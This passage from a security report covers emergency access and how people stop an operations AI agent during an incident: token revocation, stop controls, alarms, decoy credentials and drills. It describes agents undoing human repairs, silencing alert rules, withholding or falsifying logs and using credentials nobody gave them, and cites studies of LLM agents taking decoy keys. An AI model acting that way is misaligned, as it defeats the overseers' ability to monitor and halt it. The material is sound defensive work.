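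9. Replace every secret that the agent or an unsafe computer may have read.
10. Test the key, seal it in a new bag and return it to the safe. Otherwise the holders may find the safe empty next time.

### The clean workstation

A clean workstation is a computer reserved for administration that no agent runs on or can manage. The holders need one because a security key does not protect the session that follows the sign-in. Google Cloud notes that access tokens on a developer's workstation are generally accessible locally, and that if someone copies one, the thief's actions appear in the logs as the user's own. A coding agent that can read its user's files could gain access to an emergency session this way, even without hostile intent.

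Signing in again on the same laptop doesn't help. Google Cloud warns that an attacker who still has access to a workstation may copy the new tokens too.

Google has found it hard to give people a second, more trusted computer. Barrett and colleagues report that users come to want the same features on both machines, and that maintenance suffers when managers turn to other concerns. A small company needs only one or two such laptops and uses them a few times a year, so missing features matter less than they do at Google. Neglect is a bigger problem, because the laptop may have a flat battery and be a year behind on updates when someone needs it. An engineer should charge and update it on a fixed date each quarter.

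The laptop needs a browser, the cloud provider's command-line tools and saved copies of the repair scripts. It should have no email, chat, coding assistant or browser extensions, and nobody should sign in to a browser profile that syncs extensions from other computers. The holders should not download scripts from a repository that the agent can edit, since that would let the agent's code run with the emergency credential's permissions.

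### Stopping the agent before repairing anything

An agent that is still running may treat people's repairs as faults and undo them, as a policy-repair program can. It may also read a new password that someone creates during the repair, and its continuing changes make it harder to work out from the logs what went wrong.

Stopping the agent can cause problems if it is adding servers to cope with rising traffic or is halfway through moving a database. Google Cloud offers a partial stop, in which a deny policy blocks selected operations but leaves the agent's account in place. A partial stop suits a fault that people understand. If they don't know what the agent is doing, a complete stop is safer, and they can add servers by hand. Pausing the agent also makes sense in an outage it did not cause, because it may attempt its own repair while people are working on theirs.

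To stop an agent completely, people have to disable its identities, cut off its existing tokens, halt the pipelines and scheduled jobs it can use, and look for identities it has created. Disabling the identities first keeps the agent from obtaining new tokens. On Google Cloud, every program that uses a disabled service account loses access at once, so the agent should have an account that nothing else uses. Otherwise people may hesitate to disable it.

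Disabling an identity does not always end the tokens it already has. Many services check only a token's signature and expiry time, without asking whether the account is still active. The main cloud providers differ in how quickly people can cut off a token:

| Type of access | Token lifetime | How people can end access sooner |
|---|---|---|
| AWS role | One hour by default, up to 12 hours | Attach a policy to the role that denies everything to existing sessions |
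| Google Cloud service account | Up to one hour by default, up to 12 hours if extended | Disable or delete the account, or apply a deny policy |
| Entra ID user, most applications | One hour by default | The application itself has to reject the token |
| Entra ID user, applications with continuous access evaluation | Up to 28 hours | Disable the account or revoke its sessions; this can take up to 15 minutes |

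The default and maximum for AWS come from AWS's security blog. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that attaches the denying policy. The policy blocks sessions that began before someone pressed the button or within about 30 seconds afterwards. An agent that assumes the role again a minute later is unaffected, so people also have to remove its permission to assume the role. A policy based on session start time also has no effect on long-term access keys, which people must disable separately.

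On Google Cloud, nobody can revoke a service account's token, but disabling the account stops the token from working. If someone re-enables the account before the token expires, the token works again. Google Cloud therefore tells customers to wait at least 60 minutes before re-enabling the account, or longer if they have extended the token's lifetime.

Microsoft's steps for revoking a user's access in Entra ID are to disable the account, revoke its refresh tokens (which programs exchange for new access tokens), and disable the user's devices, in that order. These steps matter for agents that work with the permissions of the person who launched them. But many web applications also issue their own session tokens, which Entra ID cannot directly revoke.

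Continuous access evaluation narrows this gap. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains that Entra ID and the application notify each other of security events, so the application can reject a token before it expires. Exchange Online, Teams and SharePoint Online were the first services to support it. Because the application no longer depends on expiry, Microsoft lets these tokens last up to 28 hours and says this does not weaken security. This is reasonable if somebody triggers the revocation and the notice arrives, but a stolen token that nobody knows about may work for more than a day.

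Revoking the agent's tokens does not cancel work the agent has already handed to other programs. If it submitted a change to the deployment pipeline a minute earlier, the pipeline will still apply the change under its own identity. People therefore have to pause the pipeline, its queue and any scheduled job the agent could have edited.

Finally, people search the logs for identities the agent created. Google Cloud advises looking for new service-account keys, user accounts and SSH keys (which open a command line on a server), and for cases where one account acted as another. The search should cover logs from well before the first visible damage. People should also check what each new identity created, and disable the identities rather than delete them to keep the evidence.

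### A timeline

With illustrative figures, the emergency might run as follows:

| Minutes after the alarm | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The alarm sounds |
| 10 | People decide to use the emergency credential |
| 35 | A holder opens the safe |
| 45 | The holder signs in on the clean workstation |
| 47 | The holder disables the agent's identity |
| 107 | The last unrevoked one-hour token expires |

The agent may have obtained a new token just before minute 47, so people have to count a full hour from then. With 12-hour tokens, the last one would expire at minute 767, almost 13 hours after the alarm.

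The agent can work unhindered for 47 minutes. The PocketOS agent needed nine seconds for one deletion, and at that speed 47 minutes is enough for more than 300. Halving the time for every step would still leave the agent more than 20 minutes. The emergency credential lets people regain control of the system, but it cannot prevent fast damage. For that, a company has to rely on limits on the agent's permissions, delays before deletions become final, and backups.

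### A stop control for the on-call engineer

Much of the delay comes from fetching and using a powerful credential. If an on-call engineer's normal account still works, the engineer can use the narrow permission to disable the agent instead, and stop it at minute 12 after deciding at minute 10. Combining this with revocation makes the largest difference:

| How people stop the agent | Agent disabled | Last old token stops working |
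|---|---|---|
| Emergency credential, one-hour tokens, no revocation | Minute 47 | Minute 107 |
| Emergency credential, continuous access evaluation | Minute 47 | By about minute 62 |
| Emergency credential, AWS revocation | Minute 47 | About minute 48 |
| Stop control, one-hour tokens, no revocation | Minute 12 | Minute 72 |
| Stop control, AWS revocation | Minute 12 | About minute 13 |

The decision may also take less than ten minutes, because people are likely to hesitate less than they would before opening a safe and using an account with full administrative power.

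A stop control can easily give engineers too much power. To revoke a role's sessions on AWS, an engineer needs permission to attach policies to the role. The same permission would let the engineer, or a thief using the engineer's account, give the agent more access. The company can avoid this by giving the permission to a small program whose only command stops the agent. Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services* (2024) describes a similar restriction on Google's own engineers, who use "safe proxies" that carry out only predefined commands and require a second person's approval for risky ones.

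The agent should also be unable to reverse the stop. An agent with administrator rights might use another identity in the same account to remove a policy from its role, but it cannot remove a rule that the company sets in its management account. AWS's *Use a Deny policy to revoke active user permissions* recommends preparing such a rule in advance for people's accounts, and a company can do the same for an agent's role. AWS's *Revoke active IAM role sessions created by permission sets* advises automating every step that does not require the web console. Google Cloud suggests writing a script in advance to revoke many users' sessions and testing it on a few users.

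The broker that He and Yu built has a central counter that lets people stop the agent's changes but gives them no other power over production. If the broker cannot reach the service that keeps the counter, it rejects every request once its copy of the value is five seconds old. People can therefore also stop the changes by disconnecting that service.

A stop control can't replace the emergency credential, because it repairs nothing and normally depends on the primary path, so it may fail if the agent has locked out the engineers. But it is much faster to use, and someone who steals it can only interrupt the agent. An interruption could still hurt a company that relies on its agent to handle traffic peaks. One person should be able to stop the agent, but restarting it should require two people.

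### Approval by a second person and on a second device

During the repair, someone may make a mistake, abuse the access or act on false information. Barrett and colleagues distinguish two kinds of approval that Google uses against these risks. In one, multi-party authorization, a second person has to approve a request. This protects against an employee acting alone and an intruder who controls one person's workstation, but it offers little protection if an intruder controls many workstations, including the approver's.

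In what Google calls three-factor authorization, the person who made a request must confirm it on a second platform, such as a phone with tight security settings. The production system carries out the request only after a separate service confirms, with a cryptographic signature, that the phone displayed it and the user accepted it. An intruder who controls every office workstation still cannot approve a request, but a dishonest employee can, because the same person makes and confirms it. For strong protection, Barrett and colleagues recommend also having a coworker approve the request on an ordinary web page.

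A second person adds little if that person cannot refuse. An engineer may not want to reject a manager's request in person, and the pressure is probably worse at night while customers are losing data. Barrett and colleagues suggest letting approvers refer a doubtful approval to a security team afterwards. The printed emergency procedure can also state that either person may halt the repair, but that neither may prevent the agent from being stopped.

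Google requires a second person's approval even for emergency access to its most sensitive services, and this access typically lasts less than a day. The one exception is during a lockout, when a single engineer may open a command line on a machine without approval. Google keeps the keys for this offline on tamper-resistant hardware and logs a complete transcript of each session. The 200-person company doesn't need this exception because its two-person rule doesn't depend on approval software that may have failed.

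### The Bybit theft

Requiring approval from several people did not prevent a theft at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, on or about 21 February 2025. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) puts the loss at about $1.5 billion. Bybit kept the money in a digital wallet that required at least three people to sign each transaction, and the signers used a web application made by another company, Safe.

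The attackers first got into a Safe developer's computer. The Daily Hodl (2025) quotes a statement by Safe that this developer was one of very few staff with higher access. Safe required its developers to repeat multi-factor authentication for AWS every 12 hours. CryptoSlate's *Safe’s internal investigation reveals developer’s laptop breach led to Bybit hack* reports that the attackers tried to register their own authentication device and failed. They then used malicious software on the developer's computer to take over open AWS sessions that had already passed multi-factor authentication.

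The attackers then changed the code of Safe's web application. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct how the altered code worked. It behaved normally for other customers. When a Bybit signer approved a transaction, the code saved a copy of it, replaced it with a different one and sent that to the signer's wallet for signature. It then put the original details back, so the next signer also saw a routine transfer. The transaction the signers actually signed replaced the program controlling Bybit's wallet with one written by the attackers. All the signatures were genuine, so the wallet accepted them.

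Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, he said that every signer had seen the correct address on the screen. Rivas and colleagues infer much the same from the code, but they cannot tell what appeared on the signers' hardware wallets, the separate devices that hold the signing keys. Some models ask the owner to approve a transaction without showing its contents. Others would have shown the real transaction, mostly as a long string of unreadable characters. One field had changed from 0 to 1, which could have been a warning, but Bybit had legitimately signed a similar transaction on 14 January.

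Rivas and colleagues fault the signers for not checking what they signed, but also argue that companies should expect such lapses. The second point is more useful for designing an emergency path. A fourth signer looking at the same web application would probably have signed too. A clean workstation would not have helped either, because the false code came from Safe's own website. The hardware wallets were a second platform, but one protects people only if they can understand what it displays.

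Rivas and colleagues suggest that Bybit should have used a simpler wallet program limited to the transfers it needed, because a device could have displayed those in readable form. They also suggest a separate service to check each transaction against fixed rules. In an emergency repair, the equivalent is a short command with one clear effect, such as disabling a named role. The second person can check the result from another device with a read-only account, using the cloud provider's records rather than a dashboard that the agent can change. An agent that makes a mistake is much less likely than state-sponsored thieves to falsify a display, but it could easily break the program that fills in a dashboard.

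### Closing the emergency

A repair can take time to have an effect, so people may think it has failed. Microsoft warns that changes to sign-in policies and group membership can take up to a day to reach services such as Exchange Online. An engineer who corrects a faulty policy and sees no improvement may loosen it further, leaving the company with a weaker policy than it had before. Revoking the affected users' sessions applies the change immediately.

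The holders then sign out of every site they used, revoke the emergency account's sessions from a working administrator account, and shut down the clean workstation. They also remove any permission or policy exemption they added for the repair. If an application issued its own session token, someone has to end that session within the application.

Once the agent has stopped and can't read new secrets, the company replaces the secrets it could read, which may be far more than it is known to have used. For a service-account key, Google Cloud recommends creating a new key, installing it wherever programs need it, and disabling the old one to check that everything still works before deleting it. The security key doesn't need replacing if it stayed with the holders, because its private key never left the device. If someone typed its PIN on any computer other than the clean workstation, an engineer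 should change the PIN.

Two people decide when to restart the agent. They should first fix the cause of the emergency and give the agent a new identity with fewer permissions, so that no token from before the emergency still works for it. Someone also updates the clean workstation and gives the written times and the bag's number to whoever reviews the credential's use.

The engineer and the finance director then test the key and seal it in a new bag with a new number. If the engineer has changed the PIN of the key in the office safe, someone also has to visit the lawyer's office, because the sealed envelope in the safe there still contains the old PIN.

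## Watching every use and testing the path

An emergency account normally goes unused for months, so every sign-in to one justifies an immediate alert, even at night. Microsoft describes how to set up this alert in Azure Monitor, its logging and alerting service. Entra ID sends its sign-in log there, and a rule searches the log at regular intervals for the emergency accounts. If the rule finds any entries, it raises an alert at severity 0, the most urgent level, and contacts people by email, text message, push notification or phone.

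Microsoft's sample search does not filter entries by result, so a failed sign-in also triggers the alarm. A failure may mean that someone has discovered the account, or that a holder is at the clean workstation with a key that no longer works. Anyone on the internet who guesses the account's name can also cause failures, so the name should be hard to guess. The rule should search for the account's permanent identifier rather than its name.

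If the search runs every 15 minutes, someone could use the account for 15 minutes, plus the time the entry takes to reach the log, before a phone rings. The alarm should go to several people, including at least one who holds no part of the credential. In the 200-person company, the engineers, the finance director and the office manager each know a PIN or a combination, so the company adds its outside consultant to the list.

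### When the agent runs the logging system

Anyone with Microsoft's Monitoring Contributor role can create an alert rule. An operations agent may well have that role, because tuning noisy alerts is a reasonable job for it. It could then probably also disable the alert for emergency access, for instance while cleaning up rules that have not fired for a year.

The alarm depends on the export of the sign-in log, the log store, the rule, the list of phone numbers, and the service that makes the calls. An agent that can change any of these can silence the alarm, perhaps by accident while shutting down a log store to save money. The rule can't detect missing logs, because its count is zero both when nobody has signed in and when no logs arrive.

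A second alarm can close this gap. A small program signs in to an ordinary test account every hour, and a similar rule reports each sign-in to a service at another company. If a report doesn't arrive, that service phones people.

The 200-person company already has its alarms in the log account. It sends the Entra ID sign-in log there too and keeps the copies in write-once storage, which protects entries only after they arrive. If the logs pass through a server that the agent manages, the agent can withhold or falsify them on the way, so Entra ID and AWS should deliver them directly.

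A hash chain also helps detect changes to the log. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so anyone who alters an old entry has to recalculate all the later ones. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, used such chains to record experiments with agents, and warns that someone who can replace all the evidence can also recompute the chain. The company can guard against this by sending the latest fingerprint to its lawyer every evening, because an altered log would not match the fingerprints the lawyer already has.

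People should get the alarm by phone call or text message as well as by email or chat, because an agent with access to a mailbox could delete the email before anyone reads it. The phone list and the account used to make the calls belong in the protected set of the reach graph.

### Reviewing each use

After an alarm, someone saves the logs from Entra ID and from the other systems the holder used. Microsoft asks a review team to decide whether the sign-in was a planned drill, a response to an emergency in which no administrator could use a regular account, or misuse. The team then checks whether the holder's actions matched the purpose of the sign-in.

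The times the holders wrote down make this much easier. Suppose they noted one sign-in at 3:45, but the log has another at 4:10 from a different address. The emergency was real, but someone may have stolen the session or taken advantage of the confusion. A holder can also misuse an authorized sign-in, for example by stopping the agent and then reading a colleague's email.

A reviewer has to understand the work and be willing to find fault with the person who did it. According to Barrett and colleagues, Google divides the job. Each team reviews its own members' emergency access, for instance by going through the past week's uses at a weekly meeting. Colleagues know what the work requires, so they can notice when someone repeatedly opens a resource they probably don't need. They also learn which everyday tools are missing.

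A central group at Google searches for intruders, because an attacker who moves from team to team may leave only one or two odd actions in each, too few for any single team to see the pattern. The central group can also add tripwires that few people know about. Google attaches a reference, such as a ticket number, to logged actions, so a program can check that an employee who opened a customer's payment details was working on that customer's case.

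The 200-person company can't staff a central group, so its engineers review each use within a week. The outside consultant searches every system's logs for intruders each quarter.

Reviewers can do little if the log lacks detail. An entry showing that someone disabled a named role is easy to judge, but an open-ended session leaves a much poorer record. Barrett and colleagues explain that even a full transcript is hard to audit. Output from programs that redraw the whole screen makes sense only when replayed, and several sessions can share one connection, which mixes their records. If the holder ran a script, the reviewer also needs the script. Holders should therefore use single commands where possible and save every script they run. The reviewer can then compare the system's settings before and after the session.

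### Decoy credentials

The emergency account's alarm sounds only when someone tries to sign in. A decoy credential, which security teams often call a canary token, can reveal earlier that someone is searching for credentials. It is a fake password or key that opens nothing and raises an alarm when anyone uses it. The company could leave one, labelled as an old emergency key, in a configuration folder on a build server, where nobody doing ordinary work would need it.

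On 26 April 2025, a decoy AWS key exposed an intruder at Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. According to the company's *Canary tokens* (2025), the intruder exploited a flaw in an automated workflow on GitHub, copied secrets, and ran a program called TruffleHog to check which of them worked. The decoy was among those secrets, so checking it set off an alarm. Staff contained the intrusion within minutes, and the decoy's location showed them where the intruder had got in.

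The alarm came only after the intruder had copied the secrets, and the investigation lasted until 12 May. TruffleHog recognises some free decoys without testing them, so the alarm depended on a paid decoy that TruffleHog did not recognise. In May 2026 Grafana Labs detected another attack and quickly replaced many tokens, but the attackers got in using one it had missed.

In Ghifiardi's experiments, removing a leaked key was enough to prevent theft, and a decoy key added only an alarm. A small language model had to export protected records from a test system. It succeeded in all 20 sessions in which a debugging page leaked the real key, and failed in all 20 with the page removed. It also failed in all 20 sessions in which the page showed a decoy key instead, and in 19 of those it used the decoy and the system cut it off.

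The position of the decoy mattered too. In two single sessions with another small model, the decoys were next to a real leaked key, and the model used the real key instead of the decoys.

In another test, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but used a decoy key it found, and the system cut it off. Ghifiardi treats this as a false positive. For emergency access it is still a useful warning, because an agent that uses a key nobody gave it might do the same with a real one, as the agent at PocketOS did. The response should be easy to reverse, like the 15-minute block in these experiments, because the agent may be doing useful work.

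More capable attackers may be warier of planted secrets. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) planted fake pages and secrets in web applications and set two AI attackers on them, with instructions to distrust convenient shortcuts. ARTEX, an attack framework that real intruders have used, reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks, while Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted one in 80 runs.

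In 51 valid ARTEX runs with the simpler of two defences, the attacker raised the first alarm by attacking a part of the application where the defenders had predicted an attack in 28 runs, by requesting a fake address in 15, and by opening a decoy page in 8, so a fake credential never raised the first alarm. The attackers came from outside, so the result may not apply to an agent already working inside a company, but it is a reason not to rely on decoys alone.

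*Perry* (Singer, Saquib and colleagues, 2025) tested decoys in an imitation of the network of Equifax, a credit-reporting company. With 10 fake machines and 50 decoy credentials, two scripted attackers still reached 86% and 99% of their goals. When the defence could also detect contact with the decoys and respond, the figures fell to 3% and 0%.

In the same imitation network, decoys delayed an attacker by 49% if it had to explore, but by only about 2.5% if it already knew the layout. An agent that manages a company's systems is more like the attacker that knew the layout. Someone should therefore place the decoys by hand, because the agent would see them if they were added through a repository it edits.

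*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) gives a formula for how many decoys to plant. If an agent can see m real credentials and k decoys and picks one at random, it has a k/(m + k) chance of picking a decoy. With eight real credentials and two decoys, the chance is 20%, rising to 53% if the agent tries three different credentials. But agents don't choose at random. The one at PocketOS was looking for a token that could delete a volume. Decoys made from a template may also stand out by their length or first characters.

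There is less evidence from ordinary companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* reports on a trial that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre ran with 121 organisations and 14 suppliers. The centre found it hard to measure results, and warned that badly configured decoys can miss attackers and give a false sense of security.

A decoy can also mislead the people it is meant to protect. An engineer who is locked out might search the company's files for the emergency password and waste time on a fake one. The printed instructions should say that the real credential is never in a file.

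### The drill

An alarm shows that someone has used the emergency path, but people also need to know whether the path would work. Faults in a normally idle safety system can stay hidden until someone needs the system or tests it, according to lecture notes from NTNU, a Norwegian university. Microsoft asks organisations to run a drill at least every 90 days and after a change in their IT staff or Entra subscriptions.

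Microsoft's checklist covers the instructions, the training of holders, the sign-in, and the ability to perform administrative tasks. It also asks people to check that nobody has registered a personal phone for sign-in or password resets on the emergency accounts. For an organisation with an agent, the drill might run as follows:

1. Give the head of monitoring the time of the drill and the number of sign-ins to expect.
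2. Fetch a key using only the printed instructions and the backup phones.
3. Start the clean workstation and connect it through the second carrier.
4. Sign in to every emergency account with that key.
5. Do one harmless task that needs full power, such as giving a test user an administrator role and removing it again.
6. Stop the agent at a quiet time, and confirm that its old tokens no longer work.
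7. Ask everyone on the alarm list when the alarm reached them, and find each sign-in in the log account.
8. Compare the accounts' roles, sign-in methods and policy exemptions with the written list.
9. Sign out, end the sessions, seal the key in a new bag and record its number.

Microsoft advises telling security staff about the drill in advance, which avoids a false emergency but doesn't show whether they would respond to a real one. To test their response, an organization can tell only the head of monitoring. The expected number of sign-ins matters because a thief could use the account during a drill, hoping that staff will mistake the alarm for part of it.

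The 200-person company has two keys and four emergency accounts, which makes eight combinations. It tests one key per drill, alternating between the safes, so the other key isn't tested until six months later. The company accepts this delay because either key opens every account.

### What the 90-day interval buys

Suppose an emergency account silently breaks at a rate λ, someone tests it at intervals of length T, and each test finds and repairs every fault. At a time t after a test, the chance that the account is broken is 1 − e^(−λt). If an emergency is equally likely at any moment, the chance that the account fails when people need it is the average of this expression from 0 to T:

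average chance of failure = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

When λT is small, the chance of a fault rises almost linearly from 0 to λT, so its average is about λT/2. NTNU's *Calculation of system reliability metrics* derives both the longer formula and this short one, and uses the short one only when λT is below about 0.01. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, slides for Rausand's textbook on safety-critical systems, calls this average the average probability of failure on demand. It is also the average share of time that the system is down.

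With one silent failure every two years, λ is 0.5 per year. For quarterly tests, λT is 0.125 and the exact formula gives a 6.0% chance of failure. For yearly tests, λT is 0.5 and it gives 21.3%, while the short formula would give 25%. Going from yearly to quarterly drills therefore reduces the chance of failure from about one in five to one in seventeen.

A second account helps much more if the two fail independently. The path then fails only when both accounts are broken, and for small λT the average chance is about (λT)²/3. Some causes affect both, however, such as a policy change that removes the exemption from their shared group. The usual way to include these is to assign a fraction β of each account's failures to shared causes. The table gives exact results for λ = 0.5, with both accounts tested at the same time:

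| Test interval | One account | Two accounts, no shared cause | Two accounts, β = 10% | Two accounts, β = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 2.1% | 0.06% | 0.25% | 1.0% |
| Three months | 6.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| One year | 21.3% | 5.8% | 7.2% | 13.0% |

Even when few failures have a shared cause, those failures account for much of the remaining risk. Lundteigen and Rausand give an example with three identical devices, of which two must work. Shared causes make up 10% of each device's failures (the fraction β) but about 87% of the chance that the system fails. β could easily be higher than 10% for two emergency accounts in the same group with the same administrators.

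Testing the accounts at different times also helps. NTNU calculates that testing one of two independent devices halfway through the other's test interval makes it about 38% less likely that both are broken at once. Staggered tests should also expose a shared fault in half the time, provided that people check both accounts whenever one fails.

Monthly drills would reduce the risk further, but people would open the safe twelve times a year and might start to treat the alarm as routine. Instead, a read-only program can check every day that the accounts exist, are enabled, and still have their roles and exemptions. This catches many faults without anyone touching a key. The program must run where the agent cannot change it.

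The rate of one failure in two years is an assumption, and a few successful drills do little to confirm it. Even at that rate, eight quarterly drills in a row have a 37% chance of finding no failure.

The formula is also optimistic because it assumes that drills find every fault and that emergencies are independent of the account's faults. If a drill stops at the sign-in page and misses a fifth of the faults, the missed ones build up at a rate of one every ten years, and after five years there is a 39% chance that at least one is present. Emergencies and faults may also have the same cause. A faulty policy that locks out ordinary administrators may also lock out the emergency accounts, and an agent may damage both kinds of account at once.

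### Testing that the agent cannot reach the path

A successful drill shows that people can get in, but an agent might be able to as well. So after each permission change, the company searches the reach graph again and tests the result by attempting a list of forbidden actions with the agent's own identity.

Barrett and colleagues describe the general method. Testers write down what a type of user should be able to do, define a set of attempts with the expected result of each, and compare the actual results with the expected ones. Each attempt must be harmless if it unexpectedly succeeds, so the company gives the tests targets that nobody needs:

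| Attempt with the agent's identity | Expected result | Why success would be harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Restart a test server | Success | The server does no work |
| Take on a read-only test role in the emergency account | Refusal | The role can read only one empty file |
| Add a sign-in method to a copy of an emergency user | Refusal | The copy has no permissions |
| Delete a dummy file from the backup vault | Refusal | The file is empty |
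| Switch off a spare alarm rule in the log account | Refusal | The rule watches only a test account |
| Remove a spare number from the emergency phone list | Refusal | The number belongs to nobody on call |

The test server is there because an attempt can fail for the wrong reason. If the agent's token has expired or the network is down, every attempt fails and the test appears to pass. In one of Ghifiardi's experiments, the agents exported no records, but all 90 of their export requests had gone to an address that did not exist. A tester should also read the reason for each refusal. The spare targets need the same protection as the real ones, or the test will not show whether the agent can reach the real ones.

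A script should make the attempts from the machine where the agent works, so that it faces the same network rules and has access to the same stored credentials. Asking the agent itself to try is less reliable, because a language model may decline an action that its permissions allow. An agent's leaving the emergency path alone is also weak evidence that it cannot use it. Ghifiardi notes that zero successes in 20 sessions are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 16%.

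A passed test shows only that the system refused these actions from this identity on that day. The agent might still get in by combining several permitted steps, using a credential it finds later, or persuading an administrator to run its script. Searching the reach graph covers many of these routes, but only if someone has added their edges to the graph. If a test action unexpectedly succeeds, the graph is usually incomplete.

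When the 200-person company first runs the script, the system refuses every forbidden attempt except the last. That attempt succeeds because the agent's key for the paging service, which it uses to call engineers about ordinary faults, can also edit every phone list in the account. Nobody had included this connection in the graph. The company opens a separate paging account for the emergency alarm, adds the paging service to the graph, and runs the search and the script again.

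## How emergency access becomes a backdoor

A backdoor is a way into a system that gets around its normal controls. An emergency path does this too, so only the last three of the four requirements distinguish them. A backdoor opens when the primary path fails, but the agent can use it or alter it, or someone can use it without people noticing. A backdoor can grow out of small decisions that each made sense at the time, without anyone planning it.

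A drill may not reveal that emergency access has become a backdoor, because the path opens as it should. People have to look for the backdoor separately, and where to look depends on how it formed.

### Emergency access as a habit

Suppose an engineer at the 200-person company has to change a setting that her normal role does not cover. Getting a new permission would take two days, so the finance director opens the safe for the emergency key, and a month later they do it again. By the end of the year the key is in a desk drawer, and the people on the alarm list no longer ask why their phones rang. If a thief used the key, or an agent used it on a laptop where someone had left it, the alarm would go off and everyone would ignore it.

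The best measurements of this habit come from hospitals, where staff override access rules thousands of times a day and the software logs each override. A hospital's record system normally gives people access according to their job and department. Patients move between departments unpredictably, so staff can open a record outside these rules if they give a reason. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital system that relied heavily on such exceptions, and found them too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. The log was too large to check for misuse, and many of the reasons were standard phrases or uninformative.

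Røstad's doctoral thesis later reported that exceptions accounted for 17% of all record views over one month at eight hospitals in central Norway, according to *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records. Most were not emergencies. The hospitals had one override for emergencies and a general one for legitimate work that the rules had not foreseen, and staff used the emergency override far less often. At Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, the general override accounted for about 15% of the documents that staff opened. A third of the override's heaviest users there did not consciously choose the reason they gave.

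*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorizing themselves. This share is much higher than the 17% but does not contradict it, because it counts records rather than views, and a single exceptional view is enough to include a record.

A larger, later study, *Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record* (Alassia, Benítez and colleagues, 2015), analysed 20,540,708 accesses at a teaching hospital in Buenos Aires between July 2013 and June 2014. The hospital's rules covered 85% of them. For the other 15%, or about 8,400 a day, a window prompted staff for a reason, which they could choose from a list or write themselves. Of the written reasons, 52% were nonsense, acronyms or otherwise unclear. In the second half of the year, fewer people wrote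 a reason. Alassia and colleagues suspect that many had learned to choose "patient under my care", which took only two clicks.

The readable answers were more useful because they showed which ordinary jobs the rules had left out. Nutrition staff, referrals and billing together accounted for 43% of the written reasons, and the hospital planned to extend the rules to cover them. Extending the rules is the main fix wherever emergency access is used for routine work. Reviewing each use helps to find such gaps, but Barrett and colleagues warn that reviews can turn into approvals given without scrutiny, after which emergency access becomes an everyday event.

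### The case for overrides, and how to control them

Clinicians have a strong argument for keeping overrides. Røstad's thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), argues that care is too unpredictable for strict rules and that access to information matters more than privacy in a crisis. Most safety-critical systems refuse access when there is doubt, but a hospital has to allow it, because a doctor who cannot see a patient's allergy record may kill the patient.

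Close monitoring can also do harm. In a survey that Hystad cites, 5.1% of respondents had at least once avoided reading something they should have read because the system would log it. Removing the overrides is also risky. When staff at a hospital in southern Norway complained that exceptions were cumbersome, the hospital gave them wider normal access than it had wanted. That would have lowered the number of exceptions without protecting any patient's privacy.

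The argument applies only partly to administrators. They also face emergencies that nobody foresaw, but a hospital override usually opens one patient's record, while an emergency administrator account opens everything. Using that account for a repair that could wait two days is therefore much harder to justify than opening a patient's record.

At a 1999 workshop, Dean Povey proposed "optimistic security" as a way to keep overrides but control them. The system lets people exceed their permissions, on the assumption that most have a good reason, but it limits what they can do, records it and makes it reversible. Reversal works for a changed setting but not for reading because, as Alassia and colleagues note, nobody can restore a patient's confidentiality once someone has breached it. The same is true of a password read during an emergency session.

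Later systems mostly add conditions before the override and checks after it. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* lists the usual ones as a mandatory reason, an automatic log entry and a later review. *Access a patient record in an emergency*, the instructions for Patients Know Best's current record system, says that registered patients also get an email about the access and that the organisation's privacy officer gets a report of every override. Patients are good reviewers because they know whether they were in hospital that day. The nearest equivalent for an administrator account is to send the alarm to the people whose systems or data the session could affect.

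The extra step may deter some people. *From Legislation to Practice*, a case study of an override for genetic reports, found that the override kept more unauthorised people out of the reports. The Buenos Aires figures suggest that this effect may fade after people have seen the window many times.

Reviewing every override is impractical in a large hospital. Staff at Rikshospitalet looked up records more than a million times in October 2010. If 15% of those lookups were overrides and each took a minute to check, the reviews would occupy about 16 people full time. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) proposes that software look for an ordinary explanation for each access, so that people review only the accesses it can't explain. One American health system logged more than four million accesses in a week, so even software that explained 99% of them would leave more than 40,000 to review.

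Other programs look for unusual behaviour. In a pilot at Oslo University Hospital that Hystad describes, a program scored about 7.3 million accesses and gave 150 of them an especially high score. The hospital passed 29 to department heads. *Behavior analysis in the medical sector* (2018) builds profiles of individuals and groups from the override log of a large Dutch hospital and compares them. The weakness of this approach is that a habit shared by a whole department looks normal.

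Muslim and Grégoire (2026), in *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework*, instead ask for evidence of the emergency itself. In their design, a clinician's request includes biometric proof of the patient's identity and measurements such as heart rate and blood oxygen. The system infers the patient's condition and releases a brief with only the parts of the record relevant to it. In simulations, the brief left out most of the irrelevant material and kept what was clinically essential. They tested the design on synthetic data, so it is unclear how often a faulty sensor would keep a doctor out.

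A company can use similar evidence, such as an outside monitoring service's report that the identity provider is down, to judge whether an emergency sign-in is justified. This is safer than requiring the evidence before anyone can use the account, because a service that can refuse access is one more thing that can fail. If someone opens the account while every system looks healthy, more people should get a call, and the holder should have to explain the sign-in the same night.

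Since an emergency account should rarely be used, people can review every use without special software. At the 200-person company, if anyone uses the account twice for the same task, the engineers must build a normal tool for that task before the next drill.

### Exceptions that gain members

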